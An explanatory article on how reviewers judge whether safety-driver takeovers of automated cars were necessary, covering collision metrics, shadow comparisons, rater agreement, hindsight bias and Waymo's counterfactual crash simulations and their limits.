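Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb does step into the road. The car is travelling at 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) and is 20 metres from his crossing point, and he will be out of its path in 1.2 seconds. If he stopped in the lane, the time to collision would be 20 / 11.1 = 1.8 seconds and the required deceleration would be 11.1² / (2 × 20) = 3.1 m/s². If he keeps walking and the car keeps its speed, the post-encroachment time, which is the gap between him leaving the car's path and the car arriving, is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 seconds.

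The measures can contradict each other. If the reviewer assumes that the pedestrian keeps walking, the time to collision is infinite, because the car and the pedestrian would never reach the same point at the same time. According to Seegert and colleagues, researchers typically use one second as the near-miss threshold for both time measures. By that threshold, the event is a near miss on post-encroachment time but not on time to collision.

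The limits are also disputed. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* (Naujoks, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2018) lists proposed limits for time to collision of 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 4 seconds. A value of 1.8 seconds is acceptable under the first two and too low under the other three. Required deceleration has a more natural limit, the maximum braking the tyres can deliver. On a dry road where the car can brake at 8 m/s², the braking required in the example is about 40% of the car's capacity. On snow that allows only 3 m/s², braking alone would no longer prevent a collision if the pedestrian stopped.

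Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, use human braking as the yardstick instead of a fixed limit. They collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 users of driver-assistance systems. From 822 of these, in which the car went on following the same vehicle, they fitted a model of how people brake after taking over. They then started the model one second before a given moment in the assisted driving, with the same speed, gap and traffic, and compared the result with what the assisted car did:

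excess = Δ*v*/*d* of the real car − Δ*v*/*d* predicted for a human driver (or zero if this is negative).

Δ*v*/*d* is the inverse of time to collision, so the excess is large when the system closes a gap faster than a person would. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. But including the excess only slightly improved the prediction of takeovers, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model also represents the average driver who has just taken over, and that driver may not be careful. It indicates when people tend to intervene, but not whether they had to.

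The same data show two problems with calculating these measures from logs. The first is missing or unreliable data. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases by hand and found 323 in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle was clearly visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the logged data. Time to collision can't be calculated for an object that isn't on the software's list, so the calculation can fail when the software has made its worst mistakes. The second problem is timing. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged, and in 78.5% of them time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. The driver had usually started to respond, but braking takes time to build up. A reviewer who uses only data from before the disengagement will usually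 underestimate how close the car came to a collision, but the later data reflect the driver's braking as well as the system's mistake.

None of the three measures is useful when a car is stuck behind a parked van, since its speed is zero, or when a car runs a red light with nobody nearby. These two kinds of cases make up 11 of the 30 disengagements in the Munich study.

### Running the software silently

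Reviewers can also compare the human's driving with what the software would have done. In a shadow comparison, a human drives while the software runs on live sensor data without controlling the car, and the log stores the steering and braking commands it would have sent. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research vehicle platform with a driving mode for this purpose, which electronically separates the software from the steering and brakes but leaves the sensors and computers on. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with first proposing the technique for mass-produced cars, as a way to select data worth keeping.

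If the software keeps running after the driver brakes, the log shows whether it was about to brake too. Fleet data can also reveal where the software and the driver would have acted differently but no one took over, which a log of interventions would not include.

The software's orders after a takeover are hard to interpret because they have no effect on what it sees next. Suppose the human brakes at 3 m/s² while the software would have held its speed. After one second, the real car is 1.5 metres behind where the software would have been. After two seconds, it is 6 metres behind and 22 km/h slower. If the software now orders gentle braking, it is responding to a situation the human has already made safer. Had the software been driving, it might have needed an emergency stop by then, or it might have been too late. Other road users are also reacting to the human's driving. A cyclist who moved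 out because the car slowed might have stayed put if it hadn't.

The first command the software issues after the takeover is good evidence of what it was going to do, and each later command is weaker evidence. To find out what would have happened without the takeover, reviewers have to run a simulation in which the software's commands move the car.

Betschinske and Peters use a simpler method to judge emergency braking. They keep the other road users' recorded movements, remove any braking by the driver, and assume that the car would have continued along its path with constant acceleration. They count the intervention as correct if the car would then have collided with another road user. Applied to a takeover, this method would leave out any response by the car's software, so it would exaggerate the need for the takeover whenever the software was about to respond.

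### How far reviewers agree

Studies of related tasks give some idea of how often two reviewers would agree on whether a takeover was needed. They usually report kappa, a statistic that is 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Naujoks and colleagues developed a scale from 1 to 10 for rating how well drivers in a simulator handled a takeover. Five raters scored 45 videos, and their agreement averaged only 0.44 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close scores. After the team clarified the definitions, two of the same raters scored the videos again and reached 0.88 on five broad categories. Some of that gain may have come from familiarity with the videos. Three new, trained raters then scored 66 other takeovers and reached a respectable 0.67, but their scores differed by more than three points in six cases.

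These raters had an easier task than someone who reviews a takeover to judge the software. They scored what the driver visibly did and were instructed not to consider what would have happened under other circumstances. A reviewer judging the software has to work out what would have happened if the driver had not taken over.

Raters also agree less when what they are judging is harder to see. In *Understanding Driving Risks using Large Language Models* (2025), two people who labelled images of junctions had a kappa of 0.927 on whether there was a stop sign, but only 0.325 on how good the visibility was. For *Potentially Critical Driving Situations During "Blue-light" Driving*, three raters watched 62 minutes of video from emergency vehicles. Only 54.4% of the critical situations were noticed by all three, often because the raters disagreed about where one incident ended and the next began.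 When all three noticed a situation, they mostly agreed on its type. The pattern was similar in *Evaluation of inter- and intra-rater reliability of video analysis*, a study of ski and snowboard cross, where raters agreed perfectly on crashes (kappa 1.00, from nine events) but little on contacts that an athlete had avoided (0.22, from 35).

Experts can also disagree about what the right action was. Three annotators for *CoLT-Drive* (2026) each listed the acceptable driving actions in 1,768 scenes, and their lists were identical in 78.5% of them. This is a strict test, since one extra action counted as a disagreement. Agreement was lower for hazards on the road, where a driver might reasonably stay in lane carefully or steer around the obstacle. A shadow comparison has the same problem, because software that differs from the human driver may have chosen another acceptable action.

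More reviewers help if their mistakes are independent. If each is wrong in 20% of cases, the majority of three is wrong in

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of them. The gain disappears if all three share a bias, for instance because they work for the company that wrote the software.

*nuReasoning* (2026) drops cases that reviewers can't settle from its driving labels, which a second expert audits. This is sensible for training data because it avoids training software on guesses, but it's risky for a safety estimate. Suppose reviewers find 20 takeovers needed, 60 unneeded and 20 unclear. Dropping the unclear ones gives a needed share of 25%, but the true share could be anywhere between 20% and 40%, so it would be more honest to report that range.

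### Knowing how it ended

A reviewer normally knows what happened after the takeover, and that knowledge can distort the verdict through hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it has occurred. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified more than 800 articles on this bias, and lists accident investigation among the fields where researchers have studied it. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, a paper on medical training, adds that people who repeatedly debrief the same case become especially vulnerable to it.

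Most takeovers end without incident, so hindsight bias would usually lead reviewers to conclude that there had never been much danger. After the rare takeover that ends in a crash, it would make the danger look obvious. However, the experiments didn't involve driving takeovers, and their results are mixed. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants showed the usual pattern of remembering their expectations as closer to the actual outcome than they had been. But after learning the outcome, they rated it as less foreseeable and less inevitable, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

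A review team can limit hindsight bias by showing each reviewer only the data up to the takeover, then recording a verdict before and after showing the rest. An experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) gives this some support. People who had judged an outcome's probability in hindsight gave lower figures when the researchers then asked them to judge as if in foresight. Reviewers still need to see the later images, which are also evidence. If the two verdicts differ, the log should keep both.

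## Simulating what the car would have done without the takeover

In a counterfactual simulation, engineers place a virtual copy of the car where the real one was when the driver took over, let the driving software control it, and see where it goes. This differs from a shadow comparison, in which the software's commands don't move the car. Schwall and colleagues give the fullest public account of how Waymo runs these simulations. According to the technology site VentureBeat, the company ran them on its own platform, Carcraft.

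### From the takeover to a verdict

The simulation starts from the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and from the data its sensors recorded. Everything up to that point happened on a real street, so the engineers only have to simulate the next few seconds. Schwall and colleagues argue that this can make the result much more realistic than a scenario built from scratch.

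It is safer to start the simulation just before the driver first touches the pedals or steering wheel than at the logged disengagement. Wang and Zhou point out that the disengagement in a log may come after the driver's input, and that small differences between the two time stamps depend partly on how the car processes its signals. If a driver has already been braking at 5 m/s² for 0.3 seconds when the log shows automated mode ending, the car is about 5 km/h slower than it was when the driver touched the pedal. A simulation that starts from that lower speed credits the software with the driver's braking.

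From that moment, the software drives the virtual car. It plans a path from the recorded observations, and the simulator calculates how the car would have moved in response. The recorded images show the street from the real car's position, so they match the virtual car's view less and less as the two positions diverge. This is one reason to keep the simulation short.

The simulator then checks whether the virtual car ever overlaps with another road user. At this stage, all other road users move exactly as they did in the real event. If there is no overlap, the verdict is no contact and the review ends. An overlap means only that a collision is possible, because the other road users were responding to a human-driven car and might have acted differently if the car had kept driving itself.

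Some simulations keep the other vehicle on a preset path whatever the tested car does. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) does this when it tests driving software in situations taken from crashes. This is a fair test of whether the software can avoid someone who doesn't react. In a review of takeovers, however, it would produce many simulated collisions that an ordinary driver in the other vehicle would have prevented.

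When Waymo's simulator finds an overlap, it replaces the other road user's recorded path with a modelled one. In the model, people act when events depart from what they expected, for example when the car ahead brakes or a vehicle emerges from behind an obstruction. After a delay, the modelled person brakes, swerves or does both, within human limits. Waymo fitted its models to records of real collisions and near-collisions, and it uses separate models for lorry drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Predicting what a person will do over a long period is hard, but Schwall and colleagues consider it manageable for the few seconds after a takeover, because someone trying to avoid a crash has few options.

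The procedure that Schwall and colleagues describe uses these models only if the first check has found an overlap. The modelling can therefore rule out a suspected contact, but it can't find one that the first check missed. Suppose that without the takeover, the car would have edged into a junction, and an oncoming driver would have swerved in alarm and hit it. On the road, the test driver stopped the car first and the oncoming driver went straight on. The virtual car might not overlap with that straight path, in which case the simulation would record no contact.

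With the new paths in place, the simulator checks for contact again. If it finds a collision, Waymo estimates how serious it would have been, based on what the car hit, how fast and at what angle. Waymo uses the severity grades in ISO 26262, an international safety standard for vehicle electronics, which run from S0, where no injuries are expected, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse. Because S1 covers a wide range, Waymo separates the events in which an airbag in any vehicle would probably have deployed. It expects a frontal airbag to deploy when the impact changes the vehicle's speed by 10 mph or more.

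The grade covers only the first impact, even if the car is then pushed into a second vehicle, because a car's movement after an impact is difficult to model. Schwall and colleagues checked police-reported crashes between vehicles on similar roads and found that 99% had either no later impact or one no worse than the first. For fatal crashes the figure was 95%, so the grade is more likely to understate the severity of those crashes.

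### Which version of the software drives

For its published results, Waymo ran in simulation the software version that was in the car at the time of the takeover. This is the right choice for deciding whether the takeover was needed, because the driver was supervising that version. However, the results describe Waymo's 2019 software, which it had already improved by the time it published them.

Waymo could have used its latest version instead, and does so when it wants to compare versions on the same events. But its engineers had studied the 2019 takeovers and changed the software because of them, and each takeover also goes into a library of test scenarios for later versions. The new software would almost certainly have done well on these events, but that would have revealed little about how it would handle events its developers hadn't seen. The simulation also starts with the car at the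 speed and in the lane that the old version had chosen, and a newer version might have slowed down earlier and never have got into that position.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), a companion to the paper by Schwall and colleagues, describes two ways of estimating how a version of the self-driving system would perform with no driver. Engineers can re-run whole recorded drives in simulation with that version, which covers many miles quickly. Or they can send the version out with a test driver and simulate only what follows each takeover. If a half-hour drive includes one takeover and the simulation lasts ten seconds, more than 99% of the drive is real. Waymo considers the second method more credible because so little of it is simulated, but it is much slower, and the company doesn't think either method is enough by itself.

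### A car following close behind

Schwall and colleagues illustrate the need for models of human behavior with the earlier case, in which the car slows for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross and the test driver takes over to resume speed. They add another vehicle behind the car. Some invented numbers show how much the outcome then depends on that vehicle's driver.

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the software would have braked at 3 m/s² until it stopped. The other vehicle is 20 metres behind at the same speed. On the road, the test driver kept going, so the following driver had no reason to brake and the recording shows a steady 15 m/s. In the first check, the gap after *t* seconds is

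gap = 20 − ½ × 3 × *t*²,

which reaches zero after 3.7 seconds. The simulator reports an overlap, but only because the recorded follower drives into a braking car without reacting.

Now give the follower a response. After a delay of *r* seconds he brakes at 4 m/s². The car needs 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop. The follower covers 15*r* metres before he brakes and another 15² / (2 × 4) = 28.1 metres while braking. When both have stopped, the remaining gap is

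gap = 20 + 37.5 − 28.1 − 15*r* = 29.4 − 15*r*.

A follower who takes 1.5 seconds to react stops about 7 metres short. One who takes 2.5 seconds hits the car, since the formula gives a gap of minus 8 metres. The verdict changes at a delay of 29.4 / 15 = 1.96 seconds. (For delays under 1.25 seconds the two vehicles come closest before they stop, so the formula doesn't apply, but they remain more than 10 metres apart.)

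The follower's reaction time also determines how severe the collision is. If it is 2.5 seconds, the follower hits the car at a closing speed of about 21 km/h (13 mph), which could injure someone's neck. If the vehicles weigh the same and move together after the impact, each changes speed by about 6.5 mph, which is below Waymo's 10 mph limit for a frontal airbag. If the reaction time is 2.0 seconds, the closing speed is only about 8 km/h (5 mph), and the collision is a bump.

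Other assumptions can change the verdict just as easily:

| The car brakes at | The follower brakes at | Longest delay without contact |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 1.33 s |
| 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 1.96 s |
| 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 2.58 s |
| 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 3.16 s |

Even a slow follower, with a 2.5-second delay, stops with just over a metre to spare if he brakes at 6 m/s². A quick follower, with a 1.5-second delay, still hits the car if he brakes no harder than the car's own 3 m/s². The last row shows what could happen if an engineer ran the simulation with a newer software version that braked more gently. The slow follower would never come closer than 7.5 metres, so the reviewer might conclude that the takeover had been unnecessary, even though the version in the car would have caused a collision.

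### A single verdict or a probability

Waymo's published counts are based on models that always produce the same response to the same situation. Schwall and colleagues chose these models for simplicity and transparency, and the results show each event as either leading to contact or not. Waymo also uses models that can produce a range of responses, according to the companion paper.

With a range, the simulation gives the probability of contact instead of a yes or no. In the braking example, this is the share of drivers who would take longer than 1.96 seconds to respond. Suppose half of all drivers respond within 1.5 seconds and about two thirds take between 1.1 and 2.0 seconds, with a longer tail on the slow side (a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 0.3). Then about 19% would respond too late.

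The difference between "probably not" and "no" becomes large when a company adds up many takeovers. A hundred events exactly like this one would add no contacts to the total with a fixed delay of 1.5 seconds, a hundred with a fixed delay of 2.0 seconds, and about 19 with the range of delays. In the notation used earlier, each *U*ᵢ of 0 or 1 becomes a probability *p*ᵢ, and the expected number of contacts is the sum of these probabilities.

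A model of a typical driver will tend to miss contacts that happen because somebody was unusually slow to react. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that an event simulated without contact might have been a collision in reality if the other person had been distracted at the critical moment. They also warn that some of the simulated contacts might never have happened, and suggest using probabilities as an improvement.

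A probability is only as reliable as the distribution of response times used to calculate it. The slow tail of that distribution matters most, but it is the hardest part to measure because very late reactions are rare. If the spread in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.3, with the same median, the chance of contact would rise from 19% to 25%. An outside reviewer could also find a figure of 19% harder to challenge than a plain verdict, because a verdict includes a definite claim about what the other driver would have done.

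Google's self-driving car project became Waymo at the end of 2016. In its report to California for that year, Waymo (2016) described a simulator that could create thousands of variations of a takeover by changing the timing, speed and angle at which the car and other road users moved. This is a good way to find out whether a safe outcome depended on luck. But if 5% of the variations end in contact, the probability of contact is 5% only if the engineers have weighted each variation by how likely it was. A set of variations designed to expose faults will contain too many unlikely ones.

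### Google's results for 2014 and 2015

The first published results of this kind came from Google's report to California for its first reporting period. Of the 341 disengagements it reported, test drivers had initiated 69, and in 13 of these the simulation ended in contact. *In California tests, self-driving cars still need human help*, an Associated Press article (Pritchard, 2016), gives Google's breakdown of the 13. The Google car would have been responsible for a crash in eight, it would have hit a traffic cone in two, and someone else would have been at fault in the other three.

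Chris Urmson, who led the project, told Pritchard that none of the cases had felt like a narrow escape from "a big wreck". Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, called the rate of potential collisions "not terribly high, but certainly not trivial". Both remarks seem fair. The report counted contacts but published no severity ratings for them, so readers had to take Urmson's word that they would have been minor. Still, the report is the clearest case of a company using simulation to report likely mistakes by its own software.

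It is less clear whether simulation also helped decide which takeovers Google reported. California asked for disengagements when the technology failed or when safe operation required the test driver to take control. Applying the second condition comes close to judging what would have happened without the takeover. In its report for 2016, Waymo wrote that its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, and that it had a process for identifying events that might matter for safety. It used the simulator to help judge how much drivers' takeovers mattered for safety. It reported 124 disengagements for that year.

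This suggests that simulation influenced the count, though Waymo didn't write that a harmless simulation was enough to leave a takeover out. In the earlier figures, Google reported 69 driver-initiated disengagements but found simulated contact in only 13, so contact can't have been the only criterion for reporting one. It may have reported the other 56 because the car came too close to something or broke a traffic rule, or because the driver had a convincing reason to take over, regardless of the simulation's result. An outsider would need to see the unreported takeovers to tell which.

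In the other 272 disengagements, the software handed over control. In the 2016 report, Waymo describes using the simulator for takeovers that drivers initiated. Replaying a handover is harder because the software has already stopped driving, and engineers would have to simulate whatever backup a driverless car would use.

The main text of the 2016 report also doesn't give the number of simulated contacts. It lists the 124 disengagements by cause, including 51 software discrepancies, 30 unwanted manoeuvres and 20 perception errors. Driver-initiated disengagements fell from 0.16 to 0.13 per thousand miles, but readers can't tell from the main text whether simulated contacts rose or fell from the previous year's 13.

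### Waymo's results for 2019 and 2020

Schwall and colleagues published much more data, covering 6.1 million miles with test drivers in 2019 and 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020, all in the suburbs east of Phoenix on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation, and the full record came to 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Google's figure was 13 out of 69, or 19%, but those 69 disengagements had already been screened for safety significance, while the later figure includes every time automated mode ended for any reason. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't show how much more cautious Waymo's drivers had become or how much its software had improved.

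The counts of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts also depend on how two events were classified. Waymo's cars touched something on the road 20 times. In two of these events, the driver had taken over before the contact, and the impact was somewhat worse in simulation without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted both as simulated and graded them by the worse outcome. This is sensible if the aim is to describe the software alone, but it means that two of the 29 simulated contacts also happened on the road in a milder form.

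| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated | Airbag deployed or expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 | 2 actual |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 | 1 actual, 4 simulated |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 | None |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 | 1 simulated |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 | None |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stationary car | 1 | 2 | None |
| **Total** | **18** | **29** | **3 actual, 5 simulated** |

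Rear-end contacts make up 14 of the 18 actual events but only 2 of the 29 simulated ones. In eight of those 14, the Waymo car was standing still, and a test driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind. When another car pulls out of a side street, the test driver can brake or steer away, so the contact happens only in simulation. A company that studied only its actual contacts would conclude that its main problem was being hit from behind, and would miss most of the junction crashes that its cars might have without a test driver.

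None of the 47 contacts reached S2 or S3. Of the actual contacts, 14 were S0, one was S1 without airbag deployment and three were S1 with it. Of the simulated contacts, 16 were S0, eight were S1 without airbag deployment and five were S1 with it. So 45% of the simulated contacts had some prospect of injury, compared with 22% of the actual ones. This would be expected if test drivers respond most readily to the worst dangers, though with so few events the difference could be due to chance.

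The most severe contact in the data was simulated. Another driver turned left across the Waymo car's path without the right of way. The software began to brake just before the junction and reached full braking, but had reduced the car's speed by only 12 mph by the time the two vehicles collided. Waymo graded this as S1, close to the boundary with S2. In another simulation, a lorry failed to stop at a stop sign, and the software braked from 44 mph to 31 mph before the impact. In two more, cars came out of driveways from behind an obstruction, and in one of these the software had no time to slow down much.

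The head-on case shows how much a simulated outcome can depend on reviewers' assumptions about the other driver. Late at night, a car was approaching on the wrong side of the road. In simulation, the Waymo car detected it, braked fully and stopped in its lane, and the other car struck it at 29 mph. The simulated driver took no evasive action because Waymo's reviewers concluded from his driving and the circumstances that he was badly impaired or exhausted. They were probably right, but if they had assumed he was alert, he might have swerved in the simulation, and the event would not have been counted.

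The other drivers are harder to blame in four of the other simulated contacts. In each, the Waymo car was signalling and slowing for a right turn, at a place where the road widened to add a lane or where two lanes had just merged, when another driver tried to pass on the right. The test driver took over, but in simulation the software continued the turn and the vehicles collided. Waymo classifies these as right turns by its own car across the path of a following vehicle. A careful human driver would also have checked the mirror before turning, and the test drivers evidently noticed something that the software either missed or didn't act on. The takeovers were needed under a contact standard, regardless of who was at fault.

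Waymo also looks for near misses in its simulations, but it published only the contacts and didn't release its proprietary models of human response. VentureBeat objected that without outside vetting, Waymo had room to underreport or misrepresent its results, and noted that the company had left out its other test locations. There is no sign that Waymo misreported anything. However, it wrote the driving software, the models of other road users and the method for grading severity, so nobody else could have rerun the 29 simulations to check the results.

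### What has changed since 2020

Waymo now has far more direct evidence of how its cars drive without a test driver. By the end of 2025, according to Waymo, they had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver, about 2,600 times as many as in the 2020 paper. Nobody in those cars can take over, so the company can compare their crashes with those of human drivers without replaying takeovers in simulation. Simulation is still useful before a car goes driverless, when a company has new software or wants to enter a new city and has only supervised miles.

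Models of human response have also become more detailed. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Waymo developed with Delft University of Technology. An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict, and focuses mainly on when that driver would react. The new model also predicts whether the driver would brake, steer or do both, and it keeps adjusting as the situation develops.

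Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to avoid surprise. The modelled driver expects other vehicles to follow the rules and considers several possible futures. When events depart from what the driver expects and wants, the model adds up the surprise over time. Once the total passes a threshold, the driver abandons the current plan and chooses a new one from a limited set, because a person in a hurry can't weigh every option. The model also allows 0.2 seconds for moving the foot between pedals.

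For the follower in the braking example, this means that the delay is no longer a number that an engineer chooses in advance. The modelled driver can't measure distance or speed directly and notices that the car ahead is slowing because its image grows. For a car of width *w* at distance *d*, with the gap closing at speed Δ*v*, the image grows at a rate of approximately

growth rate = *w* × Δ*v* / *d*².

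One second after the car starts to brake at 3 m/s², a following driver who began 20 metres back is 18.5 metres away. One who began 40 metres back is 38.5 metres away and sees the car's image grow about four times more slowly. If it grows too slowly for him to notice, he won't react yet. A fixed delay of 1.5 seconds would make both drivers react at the same moment, although the second has more time and may well react later.

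Schumann and colleagues tested the model on three kinds of conflict, including this case of a driver following a vehicle that brakes. They adjusted its settings by hand to fit human behaviour in two, then used the same settings for the third, in which a car turns into the driver's path. They report that the model closely reproduced when people responded and what they did. The third test is the most persuasive because they hadn't tuned the model to it. In all three, however, the other vehicle does not react to the modelled driver. In a takeover simulation, the other vehicle is the self-driving car, which may well respond to a car closing in behind it.

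Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD, short for Reference Driver, and presents it as a standard for judging how well its software avoids crashes. For that purpose, the modelled human takes the place of the self-driving car. A reviewer of takeovers would instead put the modelled human in the other vehicle, a use Waymo's announcement doesn't mention. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outside researchers can at least examine how the modelled driver responds, which they couldn't do with the models behind the 2020 results.

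Waymo has also continued to develop a form of testing that doesn't need takeovers. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes how the company tests its software in conflicts that other road users start and that require urgent evasive action. The tests don't depend on which dangers a test driver happened to meet or chose to act on. Reviewing takeovers can reveal dangers that the software itself creates, for instance by pulling out in front of someone, but these tests would not, because other road users start all of the conflicts.

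Some researchers want to replace much of the simulator with a world model, a neural network that predicts what a car's cameras would see next. Such a network could, in principle, show the street as the car would have seen it without the takeover. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes a benchmark for this ability. Real driving produces only one outcome, so the benchmark uses a conventional simulator, CARLA, to rerun the same situation with the car acting differently. The other vehicle follows a fixed script each time. A network can therefore do well on the benchmark without being able to predict how a following driver would react, and the verdict in the braking example depended on that reaction.

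These advances are of limited use without the software that was driving. Wang and Zhou had records of more than 16,000 takeovers in cars with driver assistance, but they note that they can't tell from this data how a conflict would have developed if the assistance had stayed on.

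## How far these simulations can be trusted

When a simulation indicates that a car would have hit nothing without the takeover, that result is about one event on one street and depends partly on facts that no sensor recorded. Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the mathematical framework for reasoning about such cases.

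### Pearl's three steps

In Pearl's method, a reviewer (i) infers from the record the hidden conditions behind what happened, (ii) changes one action, here by deleting the takeover, while keeping the hidden conditions as they were, and (iii) predicts what would have followed. If *u* stands for one possible set of hidden conditions, then

P(contact without takeover | record) = sum over all *u* of P(*u* | record) × P(contact | *u*, no takeover).

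In the braking example, the result depended on how fast the driver behind would have reacted, and a realistic spread of reaction times gave a 19% chance of contact. Suppose that this figure mixes two groups. Of all drivers, 90% are watching the road and have a 12% chance of hitting the car, while 10% are looking away and have an 80% chance:

0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 80% = 18.8%.

The chance of contact in this event is 80% if a rear camera shows the following driver looking at his phone, and 12% if it shows him watching the road. Weaker evidence changes the figure less. For example, if he was drifting in his lane, and drifting is four times as common among drivers who are looking away as among those watching the road, the probability that he was looking away rises from 10% to 31%, and the chance of contact rises to 33%. But a log often contains no such evidence. In the actual event he had no reason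 to brake, so we can't tell from his speed how quickly he would have braked.

| Hidden condition | What the log may show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Another driver's attention | Speed, position, perhaps a face behind the windscreen | Whether he would have reacted in time |
| Another driver's intention | Path so far, indicators | Whether he was going to give way |
| Grip of the road | How hard the car braked | How hard it could have braked, unless the tyres slipped |
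| People out of view | Everything the sensors could see | Who was standing behind a parked van |
| State of the software | Version, inputs, planned path | The exact timing of its internal processes |

Hart and Knoll deal with unobservable drivers by trying out several behaviours. They copy the scene many times, and in each copy they make one nearby vehicle brake at 2 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second, whatever the others do. They use the share of copies that end in a collision as the collision probability. A reviewer of takeovers could use this method to find which neighbouring vehicle the verdict depends on. But the share isn't a reliable probability, because the method treats all three behaviours as equally likely.

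Researchers can also settle a hidden condition by assumption, as Betschinske and Peters do by treating the driver as inattentive. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, explain that counterfactual data are scarce because producing them requires a causal model. They simulated 3,396 scenes from a real driving dataset, assuming that each driver picks a target speed and then accelerates or brakes to reach it. Their simulations therefore show how traffic would have developed if drivers make decisions that way.

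### Where errors come from

The model chosen for other road users can determine a simulation's result in advance. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes an experiment very close to the braking example, in which one simulated car follows another. At a chosen moment the simulator copies the world, and in the copy the leading car brakes. The paper reports that in a pilot run, a standard model of the following driver at its default settings produced no contacts, because it keeps very large gaps. The main experiment therefore sampled drivers from timid to aggressive, across 700 scenarios and 4,200 braking events. A company that reviewed takeovers with the default settings could clear its software in every conflict of this type without intending to mislead anyone.

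The driving software may not repeat its behaviour either. Small differences in the timing of parallel processes can change which image the software uses for a decision, and some neural networks are partly random. Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each test in *Cam2Sim* three times. Three runs can reveal large variation but can't rule out a rare failure. If all three end without contact, the true probability of contact could still be as high as 63% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). After 100 runs without contact, that limit falls to 3%.

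Engineers can partly check for this by starting the simulation several seconds before the takeover. The software was still driving then, so its simulated commands should match those in the log. If they differ, there is little reason to trust the simulation after the takeover.

The virtual car also has to respond to commands as the real one would. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found persistent differences between simulated and real tests in what the car perceived and how it carried out commands. The tests used a small-scale vehicle on simple tracks, so the size of the differences can't be applied to a robotaxi, although similar problems are likely there, according to the study. Even a small delay matters in traffic. If the real brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than the simulated ones, a car at 40 km/h travels another 2.2 metres.

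### Why early takeovers are harder to judge

These errors grow with the time since the takeover. If a model gets another vehicle's acceleration wrong by 0.5 m/s², its error in position after *t* seconds is

½ × 0.5 × *t*²,

or 0.25 metres after one second, 2.25 metres after three and 9 metres after six. In the braking example, the follower with a 2.5-second delay hits the car 4.1 seconds after the takeover, so even that simple case requires a simulation of more than four seconds.

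When a test driver takes over early, the test is safer, but the reviewer is less certain what would have happened otherwise. Suppose two drivers see the same lorry edging out of a side street. One brakes a second before the car would have reached it, so the simulation has to cover only that second. The other takes over six seconds earlier. In those extra seconds, the software might have noticed the lorry and slowed down, or the lorry driver might have seen the car and stopped.

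In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) tested whether driving software could have avoided simulated crashes. They rewound the simulation by only about a reaction time, because restarting much earlier could completely change what the car did. They also assumed that the software and traffic always behave identically in identical conditions. Reviewers of real takeovers can't choose the starting point, because the test driver already chose it, and they can't assume that the people in other vehicles would behave identically each time.

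Schwall and colleagues call Waymo's simulations "informative, but not definitive", and add that future models may give different outcomes even for the brief periods simulated. They also argue that a short simulation from a real event can be more realistic than a wholly synthetic one. That is a good reason to prefer it to an invented scenario, but it doesn't show that the simulated seconds are accurate, and every simulated contact occurs in those seconds.

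### Generating what the sensors would have seen

Recorded images poorly match what the virtual car would see once it leaves the real car's path. In the shadow comparison, the real car was 6 metres behind the virtual one after two seconds. A pedestrian 10 metres ahead of the virtual car would then be 16 metres from the real camera, and would appear more than a third smaller in the recording than he should. A van might also hide someone from the real car who would be in plain view from the virtual one. Engineers can avoid using the images by giving the planning software a corrected list of objects, but they then assume that the car would have detected everything on the list, and in many takeovers the reviewer wants to find out whether it would have.

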